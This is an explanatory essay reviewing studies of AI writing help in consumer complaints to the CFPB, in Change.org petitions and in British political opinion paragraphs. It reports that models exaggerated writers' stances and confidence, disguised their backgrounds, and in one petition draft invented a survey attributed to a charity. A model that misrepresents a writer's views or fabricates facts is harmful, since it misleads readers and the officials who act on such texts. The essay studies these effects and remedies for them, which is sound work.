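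Likely-AI complaints did better in every version of the analysis, so it is reasonable to think that firms responded more favourably to them. How much of the difference was due to the model is much less certain than the interval suggests. Shin and colleagues note that chatbots may have drawn in people who would not otherwise have complained and whose cases may be different, which was one of their reasons for running experiments.

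### The same facts in better words

In the experiments, people imagined that they handled complaints for a financial firm, read several, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Shin and colleagues first checked whether volunteers judge complaints at all like real firms do. They showed 216 people a selection from 108 complaints written before 2022, half of which had won money. The volunteers leaned slightly the same way as the firms, giving an average of 4.75 to the complaints that had won money and 4.20 to the others.

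A second group of 212 people said what they would ask ChatGPT to improve in such complaints. Clarity, coherence and professionalism ranked highest, and politeness ranked near the bottom. Shin and colleagues then chose 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT produce three edited versions of each, one for each of the top three qualities. A third group of 490 people agreed that the edits worked. Their ratings of professionalism, for example, rose from 4.16 to about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, whichever quality ChatGPT had been asked to improve.

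The three main experiments had 1,010 participants in all. Nobody saw two versions of the same complaint.

| Experiment | Participants | Texts | Rise in willingness to pay, on the 1 to 7 scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 members of the public | 20 complaints, each with three edited versions | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | The same | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
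| 3 | 406 people who had worked in finance | 50 complaints, each with a clearer version, matched in length | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

The rise of 0.31 is more than half the gap between complaints that had won money from a real firm and those that had not.

ChatGPT's edits in the first two experiments were longer than the originals. In the third, which matched length, the effect was about half as big. Participants may have rewarded length, much as Petty's students responded to the number of arguments when their own fees were not at stake. But the third experiment also used different complaints and only one kind of edit, so length may not explain the whole difference.

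The size of the effect also depended on how closely people attended to the writing. In an experiment from the 2025 version, 400 people with finance experience first rated each complaint for clarity or professionalism and were instructed to use that quality as their main criterion. Editing raised their willingness to pay by 1.01 points. Real complaint handlers get no such instruction, and they have a budget, a manager and the customer's account history. The participants decided about imaginary money, and none of them knew which complaints ChatGPT had edited.

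Even so, these experiments are the best evidence in the paper for a presentation effect. In the database, Shin and colleagues could hold the content of complaints constant only with an embedding, which may not capture whether a complaint asks for a refund or names the amount. In the experiments, they compared versions of the same complaint and took care that the edits were only stylistic. The benefit may also depend on who is reading. A firm has to respond to a complaint that the CFPB forwards, but nobody has to sign a petition, and an AI writing tool on Change.org did not improve petitions' results.

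### Do models act as an equaliser?

Shin and colleagues go further, describing models as an equaliser that gives the "largest persuasive gains" to people who may have struggled most to make their case. Their evidence is the negative residual, which comes from the same fragile equations as the 6.9 points. The residual is also evidence about who uses a model rather than who gains most from one, because the equations use a single effect for all users. A direct test would be to check whether the complaints with the clumsiest originals gained the most from editing.

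People who submit Likely-AI complaints don't necessarily find writing hard. The database has no identifier for individuals, so one person with a chatbot could account for many complaints. Some of the complaints Shin and colleagues examined were exact duplicates, perhaps submitted by lawyers or other representatives, though excluding them did not change the main results.

To put complainants on an equal footing, a writing aid would have to make up for differences in more than prose. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025) draws on confidential CFPB records of nearly two million complaints filed since 2014. Successful complainants received $1,470 on average. People with higher incomes and more education won more often, largely, according to Haendler and Heimer, because they were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach supporting documents.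 When the CFPB reviewed firms' responses and sent the firms confidential reports on the deficiencies, payments rose, but better-off consumers gained disproportionately. The university's record of the paper discloses that Heimer was once an unpaid contract employee of the CFPB.

If a complaint doesn't ask for the money back, a polished version won't either, unless the model adds the request. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get a refund may well learn to state the amount and attach the bank statement, and that advice could narrow the class gap more than better sentences would. Following it would also add a demand and evidence to the complaint, which goes beyond improving the presentation. Researchers can't tell from the database which kind of help someone received.

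Researchers also disagree about how much differences between firms affect who gets paid. Haendler and Heimer found little evidence that these differences drive payments, but Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, found systematic differences between firms when they trained a program to predict payments. If firms do differ, some people who complain with a language model's help may do better only because the firm they complain about is more generous.

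### What firms and the agency did next

The study covers complaints through March 2024, when firms had little reason to watch for model-written text. Shin and colleagues expect firms to adapt, and worry that handlers will discount complaints they suspect were written with a chatbot. If people whose complaints would otherwise fail are more likely to use chatbots, this would hurt them most.

The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and 88% were about credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025, citing surge in credit reporting disputes* (2026). The agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for the increase, according to Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026). Language models probably account for only part of the increase. An analyst in American Banker's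 *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* attributes it to several causes and adds that generative AI makes it harder to separate honest complaints from fraud.

Other public bodies face something similar. Iscenko and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, report that some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Making claims easier to write helps people who would otherwise have given up, but it also makes the queue longer for everyone.

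The CFPB has responded mostly by making complaints harder to file or easier to dismiss. Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System Buckling Under Record Volume* (2026) describes reforms that the agency worked out with companies including the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. One option under consideration would let credit bureaus return some complaints without a response, however well written they are.

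Relief also seems to depend heavily on how hard the regulator presses firms. According to the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, the share of service members' complaints that ended in relief fell from 35.4% to 7.4% between one November and the next, after a change of administration. That drop is four times the benefit that Shin and colleagues estimate for using a model.

### Help in the portal, and audits of firms

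The first of Shin and colleagues' two proposals is that regulators such as the CFPB build easy-to-use writing help into their complaint portals, for people who lack the means or skill to use a chatbot on their own. In February 2026 the CFPB instead added pages of warnings in legalistic language to its portal, and National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports fears that these will deter older and poorer people with legitimate complaints.

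If an agency tried the idea, it could offer the help to a random half of the people who open the form. The offer would be a much better instrument than a neighbourhood's languages, because chance alone would decide who got it. Comparing the two halves would show whether help raises relief, and whether the gain is larger for people with less education. The help could also ask "How much do you want back?" and "Do you have a statement you can attach?", because Haendler and Heimer found that better-off consumers include this information.

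The second proposal is that agencies audit firms to check that complaints with similar facts get similar treatment, however well they are written. This puts the burden on the people who read complaints, as Iris Marion Young wanted, and would protect people who never use a model. Deciding which complaints have similar facts is difficult, but an auditor could avoid the problem by using the experiments' design and asking a firm's own handlers to assess plain and polished versions of the same complaint.

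Anyone could once download the complaints, so outsiders could have tried a rough audit. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, describes using them repeatedly in investigative reporting. In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing the texts, saying they are unverified and one-sided. Researchers who want to repeat the study on newer complaints will need the agency's permission to read them.

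## Petitions on Change.org

Unlike a complaint to a bank, a petition has no guaranteed reader, so its author must find people willing to open and sign it. Change.org is the largest petition website. People who sign give a name and postcode, and the site then invites them to comment, so comments come only from people who have signed.

In 2023 Change.org introduced a "write with AI" tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a full petition from the petitioner's short description of the cause. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 to examine how the tool affected the texts and the support they received.

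### Eleven weeks without the tool in Australia

As with the complaints, people who use a writing tool may differ from people who don't, but Change.org's staggered launch offered a way around that problem. After a trial from April to September 2023, the site gave the tool to everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October. Australians got it only in late December. Two employees told the researchers that internal logistics caused the delay, so it was presumably unrelated to how Australian petitions were doing.

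Researchers call an accident like this a natural experiment and often analyse it with difference-in-differences. In an invented example, the share of petitions reaching ten signatures fell from 40% to 36% in the three countries with the tool, and from 42% to 41% in Australia. The estimated effect of the tool is the first change minus the second, −4 − (−1) = −3 percentage points. Subtracting Australia's change removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the time of year or the spread of ChatGPT.

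The method assumes that the countries would have moved in parallel if none of them had received the tool. Their trends were parallel over the 65 weeks before the trial. When Corpus and colleagues pretended that the tool had arrived in October 2022, they found no effect, as they should have. However, any event peculiar to Australia would still look like an effect of the tool. Australia supplied only about 20,000 of the 361,635 petitions in the analysis, and it held a national referendum in the second week of the comparison. The results were similar when the researchers compared each country with a weighted blend of Australia, New Zealand and India, which makes an event peculiar to Australia a less likely explanation.

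The comparison measures the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Using a detector trained partly on the tool's output, the researchers estimated that a model had written 67.9% of petitions in the three countries by the week of 11 December, compared with 27.7% in Australia, where people didn't have the tool but could use ChatGPT. Access therefore changed how people wrote roughly four in ten petitions, and the effect on those petitions was presumably larger than the averages below.

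### Longer, harder to read and more alike

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 110 | +54 | 47 to 60 |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Variety of vocabulary (0 to 1) | 0.80 | +0.049 | 0.047 to 0.050 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.24 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |

The reading level is 0.39 times the average number of words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, minus 15.59. One extra syllable in every eight words would be enough to produce the whole rise. To measure variety, the researchers counted the different words in each stretch of 50 words and averaged the counts over the petition. The average for a typical petition rose from about 40 to between 42 and 43.

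Petitions posted in the same country and week became more similar, with the average cosine between their embeddings rising by 23%. The mix of topics hardly changed over the period, so the increase was not simply due to petitioners taking up the same causes.

The clearest sign of the tool's arrival is the word "implement", which appeared in fewer than 1% of petition titles before the tool and in 4% to 5% afterwards. The increase came in October 2023 in the three countries that got the tool first and around December in Australia. "Establish" also became much more common, while the short verbs that had dominated titles, such as "stop" and "let", mostly stayed as common as before. The share of petitions with recognisably American spelling or vocabulary also rose in Britain, Canada and Australia, much as a model's suggestions made Indian writers' English more American.

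### Signatures and comments

Corpus and colleagues counted a petition as having drawn initial interest if it reached ten signatures, or if it received a comment from someone other than its author within 30 days. These thresholds are low, but before the tool was introduced only 39% of petitions met the first and 35% the second. Low thresholds also avoid favouring causes with national appeal, since a neighbourhood campaign can win with a few dozen supporters.

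Access to the tool did not raise the share of petitions that received a comment or the share that reached ten signatures. The estimated change was −2.5 percentage points for comments, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to 1.3, and −5.3 points for signatures. Whether the fall in signatures was statistically significant depends on how the researchers calculated the margin of error. Petitions from the same month are exposed to the same news, and petitions from the same country to the same circumstances, so they are not independent. The fall was significant when the researchers grouped the data by month, but not when they grouped it by country, where the interval ran from −11.6 to 0.95.

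They preferred to group by month because four countries are too few to group reliably. But having too few groups usually makes an interval too narrow, so the wider interval from grouping by country is safer to rely on. An analysis that adjusted for background facts, such as how many petitioners were new to the site, found no clear change in either direction. The evidence that the tool failed to help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

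The complaints study gives a rough idea of how large a benefit could have gone unnoticed. If every petition drafted with the tool had gained the 6.9 points that Shin and colleagues estimated for complaints, the overall share would have risen by about 2.8 points, because access to the tool changed how people wrote only four petitions in ten. The signature data rule out a rise of that size. The comment data are only just consistent with it, since the interval by country runs from −8.3 to 3.3.

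Many petitions on the site are jokes or requests about television programmes, which might hide an effect on serious ones. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on petitions about government and politics. Results did not improve for these petitions either. The tool did not make them longer, probably because they were already long.

### People who petitioned twice

The number of people starting petitions stayed within the range that the researchers forecast from earlier trends, so there is no sign that the tool attracted an influx of weaker writers. Such an influx could have lowered the average even if the tool helped each petition do better. The lack of an influx also weakens the hope that a writing aid brings new people into public argument. But the researchers saw only published petitions, so they could not tell whether more people finished the ones they started.

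Among 4,611 people who posted at least two petitions, those who wrote the first without access to the tool and the second with it wrote about 39% more the second time. People who never had access wrote only 6% more, so the tool changed how the same people wrote.

The results for support are weaker than Corpus and colleagues suggest. Among people who gained access between petitions, the share receiving a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, or 25% lower odds in the researchers' model (odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). For people who never had access, the odds fell by about 18%, which was not statistically significant. The evidence that access reduced support depends on the difference between these two falls, which is not significant in the researchers' own model. Second petitions tend to do worse anyway, perhaps because people whose first petition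 did well are more likely to write another, which then gets a more average response.

Among the 2,697 people whose first petition drew no comments, those with access to the AI tool did no better with their second petition than those without it. Earlier research on other tasks had found that AI helped the weakest performers most. But a first petition can fail for many reasons besides its prose, so this group is only a rough proxy for people who find writing hard.

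### Better text by the raters' standards

Petitions seem to have improved after the tool launched. Fourteen graduate students rated a random sample of 417 petitions, about half from before the trial and half from after the launch, and each petition received three ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, average writing quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43 and persuasiveness from 2.46 to 3.12. Both gains are nearly as large as the usual spread between petitions. Some of the gain may come from ChatGPT and other tools, because this before-and-after comparison did not use Australia as a control.

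The same ratings became weaker predictors of whether a petition received a comment. Before the tool was introduced, each extra point of persuasiveness multiplied the odds of a comment by 2.4, compared with about 1.2 in the later sample. The equivalent factor for writing quality fell from 1.5 to 0.9, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Why better prose may not win signatures

Nobody has yet tested on petitions any of the explanations that follow.

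Petitions compete for scarce attention, which is very unevenly spread. On the British government's petition site, 64% of the 10,950 petitions accepted between 2015 and 2017 received fewer than 100 signatures, while the top ten received 30% of all signatures, according to *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019). If the public will read only so many petitions, polished writing may help one petition at the expense of another, and the average cannot rise when every petition is polished. Corpus and colleagues measured Change.org as a whole, so they could have missed such a gain for individual users.

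This explanation works best if people browse petitions and choose between them, but most people probably don't. The researchers think that people usually arrive through a friend's message, social media or the news, and a friend will often sign whatever the prose is like. If so, the author's effort to promote the petition matters more than the prose. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may feel less ownership of a text they did not write and so share it less. The importance of promotion would also explain why good prose used to go with success, since people who cared enough to write well probably also cared enough to keep asking their friends to sign. A tool can supply good prose without making the author more persistent.

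Sameness among petitions is another possible cause. A petition against cutting the 14 bus needs support from its riders, but a title such as "Implement Reliable Evening Transport" (an invented example) doesn't tell them that their bus is at risk. Petition titles became slightly less concrete after the tool arrived. A model given only a short description has to fill out the petition with general material, and it sometimes adds falsehoods. Before publishing, one petitioner contacted the Transparency Project, a British charity concerned with the family courts, about a draft that cited a 2018 survey by the charity in which 70% of parents disputed official reports of their interviews. The charity had never run such a survey, and other petitioners may not check their drafts before publishing.

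Readers may also discount text that they suspect a model wrote. During the eleven weeks, the site did not tell them that petitions might be AI-written, although some may have guessed from the style. At least one user started a petition against the tool, *Remove AI assistant from Change.org*, complaining that the individual's voice gets lost.

### When polish becomes cheap

Polished writing can also stop being a useful signal of a writer's effort, skill or sincerity even when readers are not suspicious of individual texts. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of such signals in 1973. Suppose a carefully tailored job application takes a skilled applicant one hour and an unskilled one three, and either would spend up to two hours for the better chance of getting the job. Only the skilled applicant will write one, so the employer can infer that whoever sends it is skilled. If a tool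 cuts the time to one minute for both, both will send one and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

The best evidence that this happens comes from Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs with a price and a brief cover letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to score how well each letter for a coding job matched the advertisement. Before language models became common, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Applicants with higher-scoring letters were also more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored letters fell sharply, and the letters no longer predicted who would finish.

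Galdin and Silbert then simulated an extreme case, a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million application letters on the same site, which in April 2023 gave some paying members a button that writes the letter. People who had sent generic letters improved the most, so the tool narrowed the gap in how well letters fitted the job. But the link between a well-tailored letter and a callback, in which the employer contacts the applicant, weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which letters had used it. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 5%, but that estimate did not hold up in all the researchers' checks.

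Employers turned instead to a score based on a worker's past jobs, and the link between that score and callbacks rose by 22%. This favours established workers over newcomers. If petition readers react similarly, they may rely more on who is asking, such as a known organisation or a friend, and an unknown petitioner would lose one of the few ways to show that the cause is serious.

The comparison is limited because each study covers only one site, and because an employer reads a letter to judge ability, whereas someone deciding whether to sign a petition mostly wants to know whether the problem is real and whether the author means it. Still, effort seems to have kept some value even among letters that the tool had drafted. Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent longer editing the draft were more likely to get an offer, though most sent it with little or no change.

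### Readers who must decide and readers who can scroll past

Complaints and petitions may have had different outcomes because people come to read them in different ways. A complaint handler has to open each complaint and choose a response, so clear wording can help. A member of the public can ignore a petition after seeing its title, or never see it. Like complaint handlers, the graduate students who rated petitions had to read the texts they were given, and they too preferred the later ones. That fits the idea that polished writing helps once somebody is reading.

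The kind of help also differed. In the complaint experiments, ChatGPT edited complete drafts that already contained the facts, while the Change.org tool wrote from a short description. To separate these two explanations, researchers could prepare plain, polished and AI-drafted versions of the same petitions, assign some people to read one and decide whether to sign, and let others choose from a long list of titles. If polish raises signing only among people assigned a petition, that would be good evidence for the attention explanation.

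The findings concern a tool from late 2023, and Change.org now uses AI much more. *Change.org leans into AI with $100 million investment* (Primack, 2026) reports that the company is investing around $100 million in AI. In early 2026, some visitors to the home page could start a petition only through the AI tool. The site also offers a ChatGPT plugin that, according to *Guía de peticiones de Change.org*, asks for an exact location, the reason for urgency and the petitioner's personal connection before it writes anything. Those questions could restore some of the details that a short description leaves out. The bus passenger, for example, would probably have mentioned the quarry road.

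## Political opinion paragraphs by British writers

Researchers studying Change.org could not see the petition an author would have written without the tool. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by having each person write a paragraph alone before a model wrote one on the same question. They could then compare how readers pictured the same writer from each text.

### Two paragraphs from every writer

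In June and July 2025, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions chosen at random from a pool of 100, for example that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. The researchers balanced the pool between left and right, so a model's lean on any one topic would largely cancel out in the averages. Writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

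A model then wrote its own paragraph from either the number, the bullet points or the full paragraph. Writers could edit the model's text until it reflected their opinion. Finally, they said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, which were among the leading assistants in mid-2025. Developers have released several generations since, so the exact effect sizes may be out of date. But the three models came from different companies, and each shifted readers' ratings by about 8 points on average, nearly always in the same directions. The cause is therefore probably something common to how developers train these assistants, which newer models may well share.

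Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs, with about ten people rating each one. The researchers did not tell them who had written the texts or mention AI. Readers judged 29 attributes of the text and its writer. They scored 20 of these from 0 to 100, such as how clear the paragraph was or how angry the writer seemed, and chose categories for the other nine, such as the writer's level of education or income.

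The main comparison uses the model's paragraphs with any edits the writers made. It excludes the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would presumably not have sent the model's version. The results held when the researchers included those cases.

### How readers pictured the writers

The paragraphs seemed 22.7 points more informative, which was the biggest change, and 9.0 points clearer. Some of the extra information must have come from the model, because a model given only a number has to supply every reason itself.

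Writers seemed more confident by 7.4 points and more extreme in their opinions by 4.3. A shift of 4.3 points would hardly matter in a single letter, but it matters more to someone reading many. Random misjudgements roughly cancel out across letters, but this shift makes opinions look further from the middle, so a council would think its residents more divided than they are. Experiments with essays have found a drift towards neutral positions instead, so the direction probably depends on the task.

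Writers also seemed friendlier, more optimistic and less angry, with anger falling by 3.2 points. Lynn Sanders complained that people who expect calm deliberation treat angry speech as a failure to take part. Softening the anger may protect a writer from that reaction, but it may also leave an official unaware of how angry a decision has made people.

Readers' guesses about writers' backgrounds changed even more. The odds that readers would think the writer had a higher level of education were 5.3 times greater for the assisted paragraph. The odds were 4.4 times greater for a higher income and 4.1 times greater for being a native English speaker. For example, if half of readers took a writer for a native speaker from their own paragraph, about 80% would do so from the assisted one. Readers were also slightly more likely to think the writer was White, with an odds ratio of 1.1.

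Other research has found similar effects on style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that models keep the core content when they polish a text, but strengthen the patterns associated with dominant groups and weaken others. The models also reduced the variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50%. In the British study, readers' impressions became more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes.

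### Equality or disguise

The result most relevant to the fluency gap concerns how confident writers seemed. Readers rated writers' confidence 7.4 points higher on average for assisted paragraphs than for people's own, and the ratings varied less, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points instead of 24.1. Low ratings therefore rose more than high ones. A rating one standard deviation below the average was about 11 points higher with a model's help, while a rating one standard deviation above it was only about 4 points higher. If officials overlook some people because their prose sounds hesitant, a model appears to remove some of that disadvantage.

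Part of the narrowing is probably due to the scale, which stops at 100 and leaves high ratings little room to rise. Readers also disagree a good deal, so a low rating sometimes reflects a harsh reader rather than a hesitant writer. The figures describe the ratings as a whole, so some hesitant writers may have gained far more than 11 points and others nothing.

Whether the gain is welcome depends on why the writer sounded unsure. Some people are certain of their opinion but lack the English or the practice to sound certain, and a model that helps them do so gives readers a truer picture. Other people are unsure, and the same rewrite hides doubt that readers would want to know about. The bus passenger firmly opposes the cut but is unsure about the remedy ("maybe a smaller bus, I don't know"). A model has only the words to go on and may well make the passenger sound certain of both.

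The writers had answered some of the same questions about themselves, so Röttger and colleagues could check readers' impressions against the writers' own accounts. Readers were less accurate when they read the assisted paragraphs, which suggests that the model disguised writers on average. It may still have helped readers judge many writers correctly, since half of the writers' ratings of their own confidence were 74 or higher out of 100, and some of these confident people presumably wrote hesitant prose. Researchers could use the existing data to estimate how common such cases are by splitting the hesitant-sounding writers by how sure they said they were, then checking whether the model made readers more accurate about each group.

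Sounding hesitant also doesn't mean that a writer finds writing hard. The researchers matched the writers to the census by age, gender and race, but everyone in the sample could produce 100 words on a political question three times in one online session. Many people who put off writing to the council could not do that, or would not sign up to try. A model can narrow a gap between groups only if the disadvantaged group uses it. Röttger and colleagues warn that adoption is uneven, so the advantages of AI help could add to existing inequalities.

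### Why writers accepted the model's version

Writers edited 23% of the model's paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases and had no preference in about 21%. Convenience probably doesn't explain that preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs by then.

More than half of the writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own, even when the model had only a number to work from. The model supplied every reason in those paragraphs, although the writers had just listed their own reasons and written them out in full. Among all the writers who preferred the model's version, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

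Yet the same people disliked much of what the model did. They rated how acceptable each kind of change would be from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Seeming clearer scored 80.8 and seeming more informative 72.5, but seeming more extreme scored 35.0. They also generally disliked the idea of a model changing how readers saw their emotions or background.

The writers may not have noticed the shift of 4.3 points, because it is an average over thousands of paragraphs and readers and nobody could see it in a single text about their own opinion. Some writers' opinions may even have moved towards the text. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat and Naaman, 2026) points to emerging experimental evidence that writing with AI help can change the opinions people hold afterwards. A writer who has just read a fluent case for a slightly stronger view may now feel that the stronger view is their own.

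Others may have cared more about whether the paragraph would work than about whether it sounded like them. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people wrote replies to vaccine-sceptical posts. Those who had AI help considered their replies more effective, but less authentic in tone, than people who wrote alone considered theirs. The British writers also had little at stake, since nobody was going to send their paragraphs to an employer or a council under their names. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people with more at stake might edit more.

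### Warnings, instructions and a choice of drafts

If writers accept the distortion because they don't know about it, telling them should help. The researchers tried this on 669 new writers in late 2025. Some saw a pop-up notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and writers less open to changing their minds. Others read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, some read both messages, and a control group saw no notice. Those who saw a notice had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a paragraph.

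No version of the warning notice significantly changed how often writers edited the model's paragraphs (23.1% without a notice) or preferred them (57.8%). Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people prefer the model's text. This slightly overstates the evidence, because each group had only about 150 to 190 writers and a change of five or six percentage points could have gone undetected. The notice also described what models tend to do only in general terms, so a writer could believe it and still not see which sentence overstated their view. Software that marked the sentence might work better.

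The other two remedies changed the model's output. The researchers tested them only against the extremity effect, comparing them with ordinary output in a further study of 769 writers and 2,543 readers. In this study the model wrote all its paragraphs from bullet points, which had produced the most exaggeration. Without a remedy, the writers seemed 7.4 points more extreme.

One attempted remedy was an extra 113-word instruction, which told the model that AI help makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asked it to leave their stance alone. The exaggeration fell to 6.2 points, but the drop could be due to chance. The model may have had too little information about how strongly writers held their views, since a list of reasons usually lacks qualifiers such as "perhaps" and "on the whole". A next step would be to give the model the writer's own rating from 0 to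 100 along with the bullet points.

In the remedy that worked, the model wrote ten candidate paragraphs and software chose one. The researchers trained two reward models on the main study's ratings. One predicted the stance, from 0 to 100, that readers would see in a candidate paragraph. The other used the bullet points to predict the stance readers would have seen if the writer had written the paragraph alone.

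The software then compared how far each prediction lay from the neutral point of 50. If *p* is the predicted stance of a candidate and *b* the predicted stance of the writer's own text, the difference in extremity is

*δ* = |*p* − 50| − |*b* − 50|

The software chose the candidate with the smallest value of *w* × |*δ*|. The weight *w* was 0.688 for candidates more extreme than the writer and 0.448 for more moderate ones, because more writers in the main study had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate.

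Suppose the bullet points suggest that a writer would come across at 70. A candidate at 80 is 10 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 6.9. A candidate at 56 is 14 points too moderate but gets a penalty of only 6.3, so the software picks it even though it is further from the writer's view. The formula also ignores which side a text is on, so a candidate at 30 would get no penalty. That is unlikely to matter when the model works from the writer's own reasons, but anyone using the method with vaguer notes would need to check the text's side separately.

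Choosing this way cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, even though the predictions were rough. The program that worked from bullet points missed readers' average rating by about 9 points on paragraphs it had not seen in training. But writers liked the results less, preferring the model's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% with ordinary output.

### Why the wanted and unwanted effects come together

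The method targeted only extremity, but it also reduced effects that writers liked. The gain in apparent confidence shrank by 27.3%, the gain in clarity by 26.9% and the gain in apparent knowledge by 16.7%. These losses probably explain the drop in preference.

Röttger and colleagues trace this to how readers form impressions. Across all paragraphs, writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). The more closely readers' ratings of an attribute followed their ratings of extremity, the more the remedy reduced the model's effect on that attribute.

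"The council should keep the evening bus" is clear and sounds confident. "The council should probably keep some kind of evening bus, if the money allows" is closer to what the passenger thinks, but the qualifications make it longer, more tentative and harder to take in. People who compare answers during a model's training are likely to prefer the first sentence.

The link may be weaker than it appears in the experiment. The software scored candidates on stance alone, so it could choose a muddled paragraph with the right stance over a clear one. A method that also scored clarity, and picked the clearest candidate whose stance was close enough, would probably lose less clarity. Careful human writers can express uncertainty clearly. But Röttger and colleagues' worry about incentives would remain, because a company that sells writing help gains little from a more faithful assistant if its customers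 prefer the less faithful one.

### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026, the researchers tested whether the change in readers' impressions affects what readers do. They took 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study, all cases where the model had worked from bullet points and the writer had not preferred their own version. These were the 200 pairs in which readers' ratings of the two texts differed most and the 200 in which they differed least.

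To measure trust, 802 new readers played a game with real money. For each paragraph, a reader had 20 pence and could pass any amount of it to the author. The researchers told readers that the author would receive three times that amount and could then return some of it. To measure persuasion, 7,996 other readers gave their opinion on a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a paragraph about it.

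| Advantage of the assisted paragraph over the writer's own | All pairs | Pairs with little distortion | Pairs with much distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money passed to the author (out of 20p) | +1.56p | +0.58p | +2.49p |
| Shift in the reader's opinion towards the text (0 to 100) | +1.41 | No significant difference | +2.87 |

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the gains come specifically from distortion, not from AI help in general. But their measure of distortion averages the changes on all 20 scales, whether or not writers would welcome them, and the biggest change was in how informative a text seemed. The pairs with much distortion are therefore probably, in large part, pairs in which the writer's own paragraph had little content and the model's had much more, which would explain why readers found the model's more convincing. The comparison cannot show whether writers gained because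 they seemed more extreme than they are or because their reasons were easier to follow.

The model's version was no more persuasive when the writer's own paragraph already made a similar impression. The people who gained were those whose own paragraphs came across very differently, and many of them were probably weaker writers. The researchers did not sort writers by skill, but this is still closer to a direct test of who benefits than anything in the complaints data.

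The trust game measured what readers expected of the writer they imagined, not whether the writer deserved the extra trust. The writers made no decisions about the money, because the researchers paid every reader back one and a half times what that reader had passed on.

### Model-written messages against people's own

The British paragraphs express the opinions of real people, who could edit them. More research has tested whether messages that a model writes from scratch are more persuasive than messages people write themselves, and has usually found that single messages are not.

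*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run in late 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are very old models. The models and members of the public wrote messages for a smoking ban or a ban on assault weapons. The human writers already favoured the policy, and the most persuasive message earned a $100 bonus. Reading a model's message raised support by about 2 to 4 points out of 100 compared with reading an unrelated text, and the human messages did about as well. Compared with those effects, the extra 1.41 points in the British study are a sizeable gain.

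Readers thought the models' messages came from better informed, more logical and less angry people, and that the human writers told more stories. The models' messages almost never used "I" or related words. About 94% of those who read a model's message thought a person had written it. The models were as persuasive as the human writers, but they used more evidence and reasoning and less personal experience. Someone with relevant personal experience loses some of it from their argument when a model writes this way, even if the average reader is equally persuaded.

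*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies from up to May 2025, with 17,422 participants. The gap between model and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 30, the 1.41-point difference in the British study would be about 0.05 standard deviations. That is inside the interval, so the two findings are compatible. Detecting such a small difference required a study as large as the British one. Results also varied across the pooled studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

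Even if the average difference is near zero, someone who writes much worse than the typical person could gain a lot by having a model write for them. The average only compares a model's typical message with a typical person's.

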